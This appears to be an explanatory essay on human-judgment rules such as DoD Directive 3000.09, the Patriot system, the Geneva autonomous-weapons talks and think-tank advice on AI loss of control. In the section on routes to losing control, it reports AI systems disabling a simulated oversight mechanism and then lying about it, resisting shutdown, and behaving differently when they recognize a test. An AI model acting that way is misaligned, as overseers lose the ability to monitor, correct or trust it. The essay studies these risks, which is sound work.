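# Human-Judgment Requirements as a Remedy for AI Loss of Control

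## What human control and loss of control mean

Human-judgment requirements are rules that require a person to make a decision that a machine could make alone. The military versions mostly concern the use of force. The best known is a Pentagon order, DoD Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Officials and security analysts also propose such rules to guard against a wider danger, that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. The literature on these rules and the literature on that danger use "control" in slightly different senses.

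The crew of a Patriot battery, an American air-defense unit with a radar and interceptor missiles, faces a simple military version of the problem. According to Military Times' *Patriot air defense interception is costly* (2026), the radar detects an object, and the system then calculates its speed, altitude and course, tries to identify it, and works out whether it is heading for a base or a city. If the screen shows an incoming ballistic missile, the operator must decide whether to authorize a launch. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) put the entire flight of one Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud, at three to four minutes. Detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight take up part of that time, so the operator may have only seconds to decide. The operator risks letting a real missile land by hesitating, or shooting down a friendly aircraft by accepting a mistaken identification.

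### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify these systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts by itself and no one can step in. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning "killer robots", used this division, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches it to the Pentagon's categories.

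The Pentagon defines an "autonomous weapon system" as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that this definition covers weapons with a human supervisor as well as weapons without one. A person can also be "in the loop" without controlling the weapon until impact. A "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop because a person picked the target, even though the missile steers itself there.

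A single Patriot battery can run in more than one of these arrangements. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode the operator must authorize the engagement or the system will not fire. In automatic mode the system fires unless the operator halts it. The same radar, launchers and crew serve in both, but the consequence of doing nothing is reversed: an operator who freezes in semi-automatic mode prevents a launch, and one who freezes in automatic mode permits it. (The crew can still abort an interceptor in flight.)

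A Patriot operator is in practice "out of the loop" when the battery is in automatic mode and the operator could not realistically intervene, though the system has no separate setting for this. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had followed Patriot for more than 35 years, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. Human Rights Watch had already reached a similar view, counting weapons with only token supervision as fully autonomous. A system's label therefore describes the control its designers allowed for, which may be more than the operator has in practice.

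There are still good military reasons for the automatic mode. Engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and too complicated for a person to approve each step, and a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried. Hawley, though not enthusiastic about automation, accepts this and warns that operators who trust a system too little can also defeat its purpose. He objects that Patriot's automatic logic is poorly suited to the conditions it works in. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

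Much of the argument over these arrangements takes place within the security community, meaning defense ministries, military staffs and national security think tanks. NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre and the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy both belong to it. The Centre's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* considers whether allies can risk taking people out of the loop when brittle automation could set off a cascade of failures. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) follows the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where several states pressed this March for binding language on human judgment and control. Part of the security community has now taken up AI loss of control as a subject in its own right. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats monitoring warning signs as essential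 to strategic stability, the condition in which rival nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or escalate a crisis. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch, the AI companies and most academic AI-safety researchers are outside the security community, though they constantly argue with it.

### What counts as losing control

AI-safety researchers usually use "loss of control" to mean something larger than a weapon firing at the wrong aircraft. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, can do many kinds of task, unlike a Patriot battery. Experts disagree sharply about how likely such scenarios are. Some consider them implausible, while others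 take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Other definitions require less. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be hard to reverse. Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, surveyed the definitions in use and found that some include failures of present systems while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. It proposes a scale from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

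In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin (2026) raises the more basic objection that writers on the subject rarely define control before they discuss losing it. Chin ties control to setting and achieving goals. On this view, people lose some control whenever an AI system keeps them from choosing or achieving their goals. This can happen with systems far short of superintelligence and, according to Chin, has long been possible.

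Whether a Patriot destroying a friendly jet counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The crew wanted to protect that aircraft and failed, so on Chin's account they lost some control. They can't undo the shootdown, but they still control the battery, because they can take it out of automatic mode a minute later and it will stay out. Chin's broad definition helps people spot trouble early, but it groups such cases with those where control can't be regained, which alarm AI-safety researchers most. It seems better to define loss of control as a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or impossible. Recoverable failures still matter under this definition, since the same mistake in a faster or more widely connected system might leave no time to recover.

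### How a language model is trained, and what an agent is

Engineers wrote Patriot's engagement logic, whereas a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, acquires its behaviour through training. Developers first gather and filter an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in that text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its "weights") to improve the predictions. Bengio and colleagues say this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

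The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it is not yet much of an assistant. Developers make it more useful through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which means scoring its outputs and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores may reflect human raters' preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, developers learn how the model behaves largely by testing it. Bengio and colleagues state that developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do.

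An AI agent is a model joined to software, known as scaffolding, that lets it act by giving it tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer to run commands on. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model produces a plan and a first step, the software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model produces the next step. Before answering, many models also write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought" that an overseer can read. An agent that must wait for approval before each command has a human in the loop, and one that works through the night while somebody checks its log has, at best, a human on the loop.

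Agents of this sort and weapons like Patriot are still mostly separate. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports no public indication that the Pentagon uses Anthropic's Claude or any other leading model in an autonomous weapon.

### Four routes to losing control

Malfunction is the most familiar route to loss of control. A component breaks, or a situation arises that the designers did not foresee, and the system does the wrong thing without pursuing any aim of its own. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle" because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The damage from one battery is local, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives a larger-scale example in which many automated systems compete for a resource such as energy or financial liquidity and exhaust it before humans can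 intervene.

Some machine errors would do little harm if a person did not act on them. On December 22, 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea when a new watch took over its combat information center. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft had malfunctioned. Navy jets returning to their carrier showed up as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that marked them as friendly. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* recounts that the ship fired two missiles at two of the jets, hitting the first and narrowly missing the second. People decided to fire, but they relied on faulty information. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag,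 despite evidence against it. Misplaced trust can also erode human control slowly, across a whole society. Bengio and colleagues call it "passive" loss of control when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they are no longer in control.

A third possibility is that the system works well but pursues something nobody intended. Researchers call this misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. It can arise because the developers rewarded an imperfect stand-in for their real goal, or because the model learned the wrong goal from good examples. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment showing the second cause, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent moved through the game as competently as before but went to the old spot. Someone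 who had watched only the training runs would have had no reason to suspect that it had learned to reach the place rather than the coin.

Unlike the coin-collecting agent, a system may work against its overseers by hiding what it does, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. Misalignment can cause this, since a system that is switched off or retrained no longer pursues its goal. A human can also cause it by instructing the system to escape control. In one laboratory test that Bengio and colleagues report, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, finds evidence that today's systems use limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios, but describes this as evidence about separate components, not proof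 that current systems could bring about a full loss of control.

Real incidents can combine these routes, as the one aboard the Gettysburg combined a malfunction with misplaced trust. Distinguishing them is still useful because they call for different remedies. Cutting the power works well on a machine that does not resist being shut off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidents, and measures that can escalate for a system that intentionally undermines control.

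### What a human check needs in order to work

An overseer, the person responsible for checking, approving or stopping an AI system, can fail for reasons that have little to do with the rule that created the role. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for effective oversight: power to affect the outcome, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. When time is also considered, these conditions reduce to three practical needs for a person responding to a machine's recommendation.

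The overseer needs enough information, and enough understanding of the system, to notice an error. The Gettysburg watch did not know that the identification system was faulty, so an unmarked aircraft looked like a threat. More data on the screen will not always help. A Patriot operator has to know how the system classifies objects to doubt a particular classification, and someone reviewing an AI agent has to judge whether the agent's account of its work is true.

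Recognizing an error helps only if the overseer has the time and willingness to act on it. During the Gettysburg incident, a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit and word of possible friendly fire spread, but no orders came in the minutes that followed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Willingness depends partly on the person and partly on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop a badly motivated overseer from doing the work badly, but argues that they can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating.

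Finally, the system has to respond to the overseer's commands. An overseer may spot the error in time, want to stop it, and press a button that does nothing. This lack of control may also undermine the other needs. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment about a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. The finding is about how participants felt, not how many crashes they prevented, but overseers probably would not stay alert for long in a job where their decisions changed nothing.

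A Patriot interceptor's abort command may fail for engineering reasons, but the interceptor has no goals that would lead it to resist the command. A trained agent's obedience is a product of its training, so developers have to test for it as they do for its other behaviours.

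## DoD Directive 3000.09 and appropriate levels of human judgment

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed DoD Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a revised version in January 2023. The directive is an internal order that applies to the Pentagon's offices, the military services and the operational commands. Congress did not pass it, and the department can rewrite it. The main requirement in both versions is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate". Most of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covers more practical matters, such as who approves a new weapon and what tests it must pass, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon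 Systems* (2023) covers the same matters in more detail.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still search for possible targets, identify and rank them, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as a person decides what to hit. A weapon that can make that decision itself is autonomous.

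Much therefore depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The 2012 version did not define the term, so a program office could have argued that an operator who chose "enemy tanks in this valley" had selected such a group. In 2023, the Department of Defense added a definition that includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but excludes a particular model of tank. An operator who picks a model and lets the munition find a tank of that model is therefore using an autonomous weapon.

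The directive covers autonomous weapons whether or not they use artificial intelligence. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) said that some autonomous weapons will not use AI, though AI is likely to play a growing part. The directive makes large exceptions for mines, unarmed drones and "cyberspace capabilities", and the 2023 version also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to include them in the directive.

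### Who approves a weapon, and which weapons are exempt

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials at each of two stages. The first is before formal development, which begins roughly when a preliminary design exists and the Pentagon commits to building the weapon. The second is before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for real operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

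Four kinds of weapon can skip this senior review under the 2023 text:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, an exemption that did not exist in 2012;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, to equipment.

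A Patriot battery in automatic mode guarding an air base fits the second description. The clearest American example of a weapon that can fire before its crew has understood the situation therefore needs no senior review. The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, whereas the 2012 version barred selecting humans as targets. But an aircraft is presumably materiel even with a pilot inside, so this limit would not protect the crew of a friendly jet. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general requirements for testing, training and human judgment, and since 2023 officials have had to document why an exemption applies.

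Another change concerns drones that lose contact with their operators. In 2012, the Department of Defense exempted semi-autonomous weapons from senior review but required those on uncrewed platforms to be unable to choose new targets for themselves when communications failed. The 2023 exemption omits this requirement. A drone that switched to picking its own targets would now count as having an autonomous mode, so it would lose the exemption, and three senior officials would decide whether to approve it.

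The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version expressly barred waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this restriction, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

It is hard to know how demanding the process is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and a Pentagon official asked about it in January 2023 declined to discuss individual systems. The review may deter bad proposals, or the exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted. Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that the revision, which lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, imposed no major new limits but turned a vague process into one that officials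 could follow.

### A loitering munition goes through the review

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It would search an area ten kilometres across for up to forty minutes, looking for one model of enemy rocket launcher, and dive on the first one it recognized without anyone checking the image first.

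The Army first classifies the munition. It is autonomous because the operator chooses only a type of launcher. If the operator had seen two launchers on video and sent the munition after those two, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt. As an autonomous weapon, it qualifies for no exemption because it is used for attack rather than defense and carries explosives.

The Army then sends its request to the under secretary for policy. Before development starts, the three reviewers must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". They also check that the munition will stay within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The design and the plan for using it must account for risks to non-targets, such as a civilian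 truck with a similar outline. The reviewers also need a preliminary legal review and plans for testing.

Testing must include a realistic opponent, in this case one who uses decoys, camouflage and jamming. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software. The operator's screen must show which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Army must certify that its operators have had training in what the munition can do and where it fails.

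Before fielding, the reviewers check results where they had earlier checked plans. They need a complete legal review, and a monitoring regime to catch changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. Such monitoring may be easier to promise than to provide. In a Government Accountability Office survey of ten officials working on Pentagon AI projects, which KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. (The survey concerned the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and the ten projects were not all weapons.)

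Once the munition is in service, a commander learns that launchers are hiding in a valley with no civilians nearby, draws the box, sets the time limit and orders the launch. Twenty-six minutes later the munition recognizes a launcher and dives. All the human judgment in this attack came before the launch. The Army will need a new review to hunt a different vehicle or use the munition over a city if the change takes the weapon substantially outside what the officials approved.

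### Judgment without a person in the loop

People can satisfy the directive's human-judgment standard when they design the weapon, decide from the tests that it is reliable enough, and choose where and when to launch it. The standard can't require a person to approve each shot, because both versions of the directive provide a way to approve autonomous weapons. Neither version uses the phrase "in the loop". The standard also doesn't require a person "on the loop" to supervise the weapon, since the definitions treat operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon.

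Readers have misunderstood the directive from the beginning. Human Rights Watch's 2013 review of the policy, which Stop Killer Robots (2013) also published, said the directive had a "basic requirement" that a human be in the loop for decisions to use lethal force. ICRAC, a group of academics who oppose autonomous weapons, complained in *US killer robot policy* that people had "widely misperceived" the policy as cautious, and that some accounts even said it promised that a human would always decide when a robot kills.

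Pentagon statements have added to the confusion. In June 2026, an official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The report was about a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, that anticipates a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The official may have described current practice accurately, but nothing in Directive 3000.09 would prevent the department from changing it.

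Exercising judgment early allows more time to think. Designers, testers and lawyers have months to consider a weapon, and a commander planning an attack may have hours, while a Patriot operator has seconds. The disadvantage is that early judgment depends on prediction. The commander in the example had time to think and the authority to refuse, but did not know what would be beside the launcher twenty-six minutes later, such as a bus that had stopped there. The time and area limits help because they reduce how much the commander has to predict. A five-minute search of a small area is much easier to judge in advance than a day-long search of a province.

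### Unintended engagements and loss of control

The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which the Department of Defense defines as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including excessive collateral damage. In 2023 the department added that minimizing failures means reducing the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is a sensible addition for a military, because never firing would otherwise be the surest way to minimize failures.

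The directive covers malfunction better than any other route to loss of control. Its list of causes of failure includes coding errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations, and its testing rules address most of these directly. The directive also partly covers misplaced trust, since the same list includes "human error" and "faulty human-machine interaction", which it addresses through requirements for screens and training. Before a system is fielded, officials can check that the screen is clear and the training course exists, but not how a tired crew will treat the machine's advice two years later.

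The directive covers misalignment in a more limited way. It counts any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed" as a failure. That would include the loitering munition learning from its training pictures to recognize the muddy tracks around launchers instead of the launchers themselves, which a good tester might discover by parking a launcher on clean tarmac. Testing works much less well on a system that acts against its overseers, because testing depends on a weapon behaving the same way in a test as in the field, as a faulty radar does. A system that can recognize a test and hide its behaviour might not, and none of the directive's testing rules deals with that possibility.

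DoD Directive 3000.09 addresses threats from adversaries other than the AI itself. The 2012 version referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning that an enemy might take over the weapon, though a few passages used "loss of control of the system" without the qualifier. The 2023 version changed the wording to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". In both versions the remedies are cybersecurity and protection against tampering.

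The exclusions matter even more for loss of control in the wider sense. The directive does not apply to an AI agent that writes code on a Pentagon network or moves through someone else's, because such an agent either is not a weapon system or is an excluded cyberspace capability. The drafters wanted to stop weapons from hitting the wrong things, and a rule about the use of force is a reasonable way to do that. But it would be a mistake to cite the rule as protection against this wider loss of control, which they did not set out to address.

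Other American policy comes closer. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump issued on June 5, 2026, requires the security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt, armed or not, is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Steerability is close to what AI-safety researchers call alignment. The memorandum leaves the agencies to work out how to test for these properties.

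### The order to rewrite the directive

The same memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. An earlier amendment, in May 2017, only updated titles and references in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original directive, called the 2023 version the first major update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle.

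The speed of adoption worried some members of Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how it was balancing speed against the risk that adversaries would manipulate autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. Analysts disagree about the directive's definitions. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring in much of the targeting software that the directive now leaves out. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update.

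The 90 days ended in early September. The Pentagon was still working on the revision later that month, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. No new version was publicly known by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text appears to remain in force. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with the forces that would use autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

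### Meaningful human control

Campaigners proposed the main rival to the American standard, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a small British organisation that works on weapons and humanitarian law, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. (It is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons.) The phrase spread quickly, probably in part because it did not specify what counted as meaningful, so governments that disagreed about particular weapons could all support it.

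Supporters of a binding rule argue that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doubts that attackers can do so reliably when a weapon's effects are hard to predict and limit. Campaigners add that it may be unclear whom to hold accountable for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

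A treaty would also be harder to undo than Directive 3000.09, which a single memorandum put up for revision in 90 days. The directive never bound any other country.

American delegations have argued in Geneva that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon, the target and the setting, so a single level fixed by treaty would be too strict for some weapons and too loose for others. They also argue that automation can help commanders hit what they intend to hit, so more manual control does not always mean more control over the result. Patriot's automatic mode is the best example. Competition is another consideration. NSPM-11 accuses America's rivals of using autonomous systems with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", and the new targeting doctrine warns that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

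The argument from speed is strong for missile defense but much weaker for the loitering munition, which has forty minutes. If the radio link held, a person could look at the picture before the munition dives. The military replies that a competent enemy will jam the link, leaving a choice between a munition that attacks without human approval and one that flies home. The real disagreement seems to be over whether to give up attacks that a person cannot check. Because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, nobody outside the Pentagon can say with confidence when the department has violated its own standard.

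"Meaningful" is hardly more exact than "appropriate," but the stricter treaty proposals define it in part. Requiring a person to verify each target an AI system identifies would bar the hypothetical munition unless the Army added a communications link and an operator. But the treaty proposals, like the directive, concern weapons, so this requirement would do little more than the directive does to address an unarmed agent that escapes its developers' control.

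### The talks in Geneva

Governments have argued about these standards for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

A group of governmental experts met in Geneva in early September 2026 to finish a draft that required a person to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. On the last day, according to the Washington Post's account in Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours getting this and other provisions removed, including requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably". The account rests on three unnamed sources because the session had no cameras or outside observers. The experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument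 but left open whether it would be legally binding.

That question went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held from November 16 to 20. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year, and most states present wanted such a mandate. The proposal failed shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, after an all-night session did not overcome Russian objections, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, reported that the United States also opposed binding rules and that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate".

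The parties agreed instead to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument over the next two years. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that only a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported negotiations. The expert group can now recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, but Russia and the United States could still block one in 2028. Until the parties agree on something, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and the November decision adds no restrictions to it, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*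 (2026).

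## What national-security think tanks prescribe for loss of control

American national-security analysts who write about autonomous weapons usually prescribe human judgment, while those who write about losing control of advanced AI in general tend to recommend other measures, such as better security at AI companies and emergency plans. The reports compared here appeared between 2016 and 2026. Most come from two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and one comes from a government advisory commission. A different selection, such as one with more European authors, might show a different pattern.

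### The human as a fail-safe

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a CNAS report, makes the fullest argument for keeping a person in the loop on safety grounds alone. It defines a loss of control as any situation in which a system stops behaving as its operator intends, which would include minor faults such as a thermostat overheating an empty house.

Scharre argues that to control a system, an operator must be able to predict what it will do, including where it will fail, and correct it when the prediction is wrong. The damage from a failure depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the system runs before someone corrects it. Keeping a human in the loop shortens that time. With a human only on the loop, the damage continues until the operator notices the problem and works out what to do. An unsupervised weapon could keep firing until it runs out of ammunition,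 and since every copy runs the same software, many could fail together and attack their own side. Scharre compares the human to a circuit breaker in a financial market, which halts trading before one failure sets off others.

He doubts that testing can replace this protection. Even a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter would produce about a hundred such attacks in a large campaign with a million encounters.

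One of Scharre's examples comes from the Kosovo war in April 1999, when an American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at a suspected radar site in Serbia. The weapons officer steered it using the picture from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer decided to steer the weapon into an empty field. Scharre identifies three jobs here: steering the weapon, judging whether the target justified the harm, and stopping an attack that had gone wrong. He thinks machines will often steer better than people, but the other two jobs will be much harder for them. The American system that protects bases from rockets and mortars already divides the work this way. Its software tracks incoming rounds and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, but an operator verifies each target and presses a button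 before the system fires.

Scharre adds several qualifications. He accepts supervised weapons where attacks come too fast for individual approval, preferably with people close enough to disable the weapon by hand. He warns that when operators trust a machine too much, the human is in the loop "in name only". He admires "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, but notes that the person adds nothing, and may do harm, when there are only 30 to 60 seconds to move. He also repeats the sociologist Charles Perrow's advice that some systems may be too dangerous to use at all.

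Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think* reduced all this to always keeping humans "in the loop". That summary leaves out Scharre's acceptance of supervised weapons and his footnote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Scharre wrote that AGI might adapt to new situations as people do but could bring "potentially more serious challenges", and he referred readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He did not offer a human fail-safe as the answer to misaligned AI.

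### Testing, talks and human judgment in 2021

Michael Horowitz and Scharre treated human control as one remedy among several in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They were concerned about wars that nobody meant to start. A ship's captain will understand a government's order to defend its territorial claims without starting a war, but an autonomous vessel will follow its programming even in situations its programmers did not foresee. If the vessel has lost contact with its operators, leaders may be unable to recall it after agreeing to a ceasefire. The other side may not know whether a shot from such a vessel was ordered or accidental.

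Horowitz and Scharre list confidence-building measures, steps that states take to build trust and avoid unintended conflict, without advocating any of them. One model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres by their ships. A modern version could cover autonomous ships and aircraft, perhaps with a rule that they fire only if someone fires on them first. Rivals could observe whether a vessel followed the rule without reading its code. States could also mark their autonomous systems, keep them out of some disputed areas, and publish how they test them. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a rival that learns to test well will also field more effective weapons. They discuss strict human control only for nuclear weapons.

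The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and defense, reached a similar position in its final report the same year. In the chapter NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners made five recommendations. They wanted the United States to:

- affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Russia and China;
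- discuss the risk of accidental escalation with both countries;
- develop standards with allies for building, testing and using autonomous weapons;
- research ways to verify future arms-control agreements;
- research ways to stop these weapons from spreading.

Only the first is a rule about who makes a decision. The commissioners endorsed the Pentagon's policy that human judgment must be involved in decisions to take life, but they considered existing procedures sufficient to implement it.

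NSCAI also rejected a requirement that a person authorize every step of a lethal engagement, calling it "neither realistic nor desirable". It preferred checkpoints at which a weapon waits for someone to review its status and authorize its next action. A weapon operating for a long time in a city would need more checkpoints than one under the sea. The commissioners feared that a stricter rule would push commanders back to unguided weapons, which might kill more civilians. This is a good objection to requiring approval for every step, but it is weaker if a person only has to approve each target. Scharre had argued in 2016 that for many uses a person could do that with little delay.

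### Why human judgment is an attractive rule

Requiring human judgment fits the way armed forces already assign responsibility. NSCAI has a human commander judge whether a strike would do disproportionate harm, and insists that people can and should answer for a weapon's development, testing, use and behaviour. Lawyers already advise American commanders on decisions to use force. A rule that keeps commanders responsible therefore needs no new theory of who is to blame when a machine kills. Holding people responsible gives them a reason to be careful but doesn't enable them to stop a system that has escaped their control.

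Such a rule is also easy for allies to accept. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because states had not agreed on a definition, and partly because inspectors could check compliance only by reading the weapons' code. They also worried that allied forces would find it harder to work together if some governments joined a ban and the United States did not. A shared standard of human judgment avoids the dispute over a ban because a government can adopt it without giving up a weapon. But compliance would still be hard to verify, which may make the standard easier for allies to sign. An inspector who can't tell whether a weapon is autonomous usually can't tell whether a person approved its last shot either.

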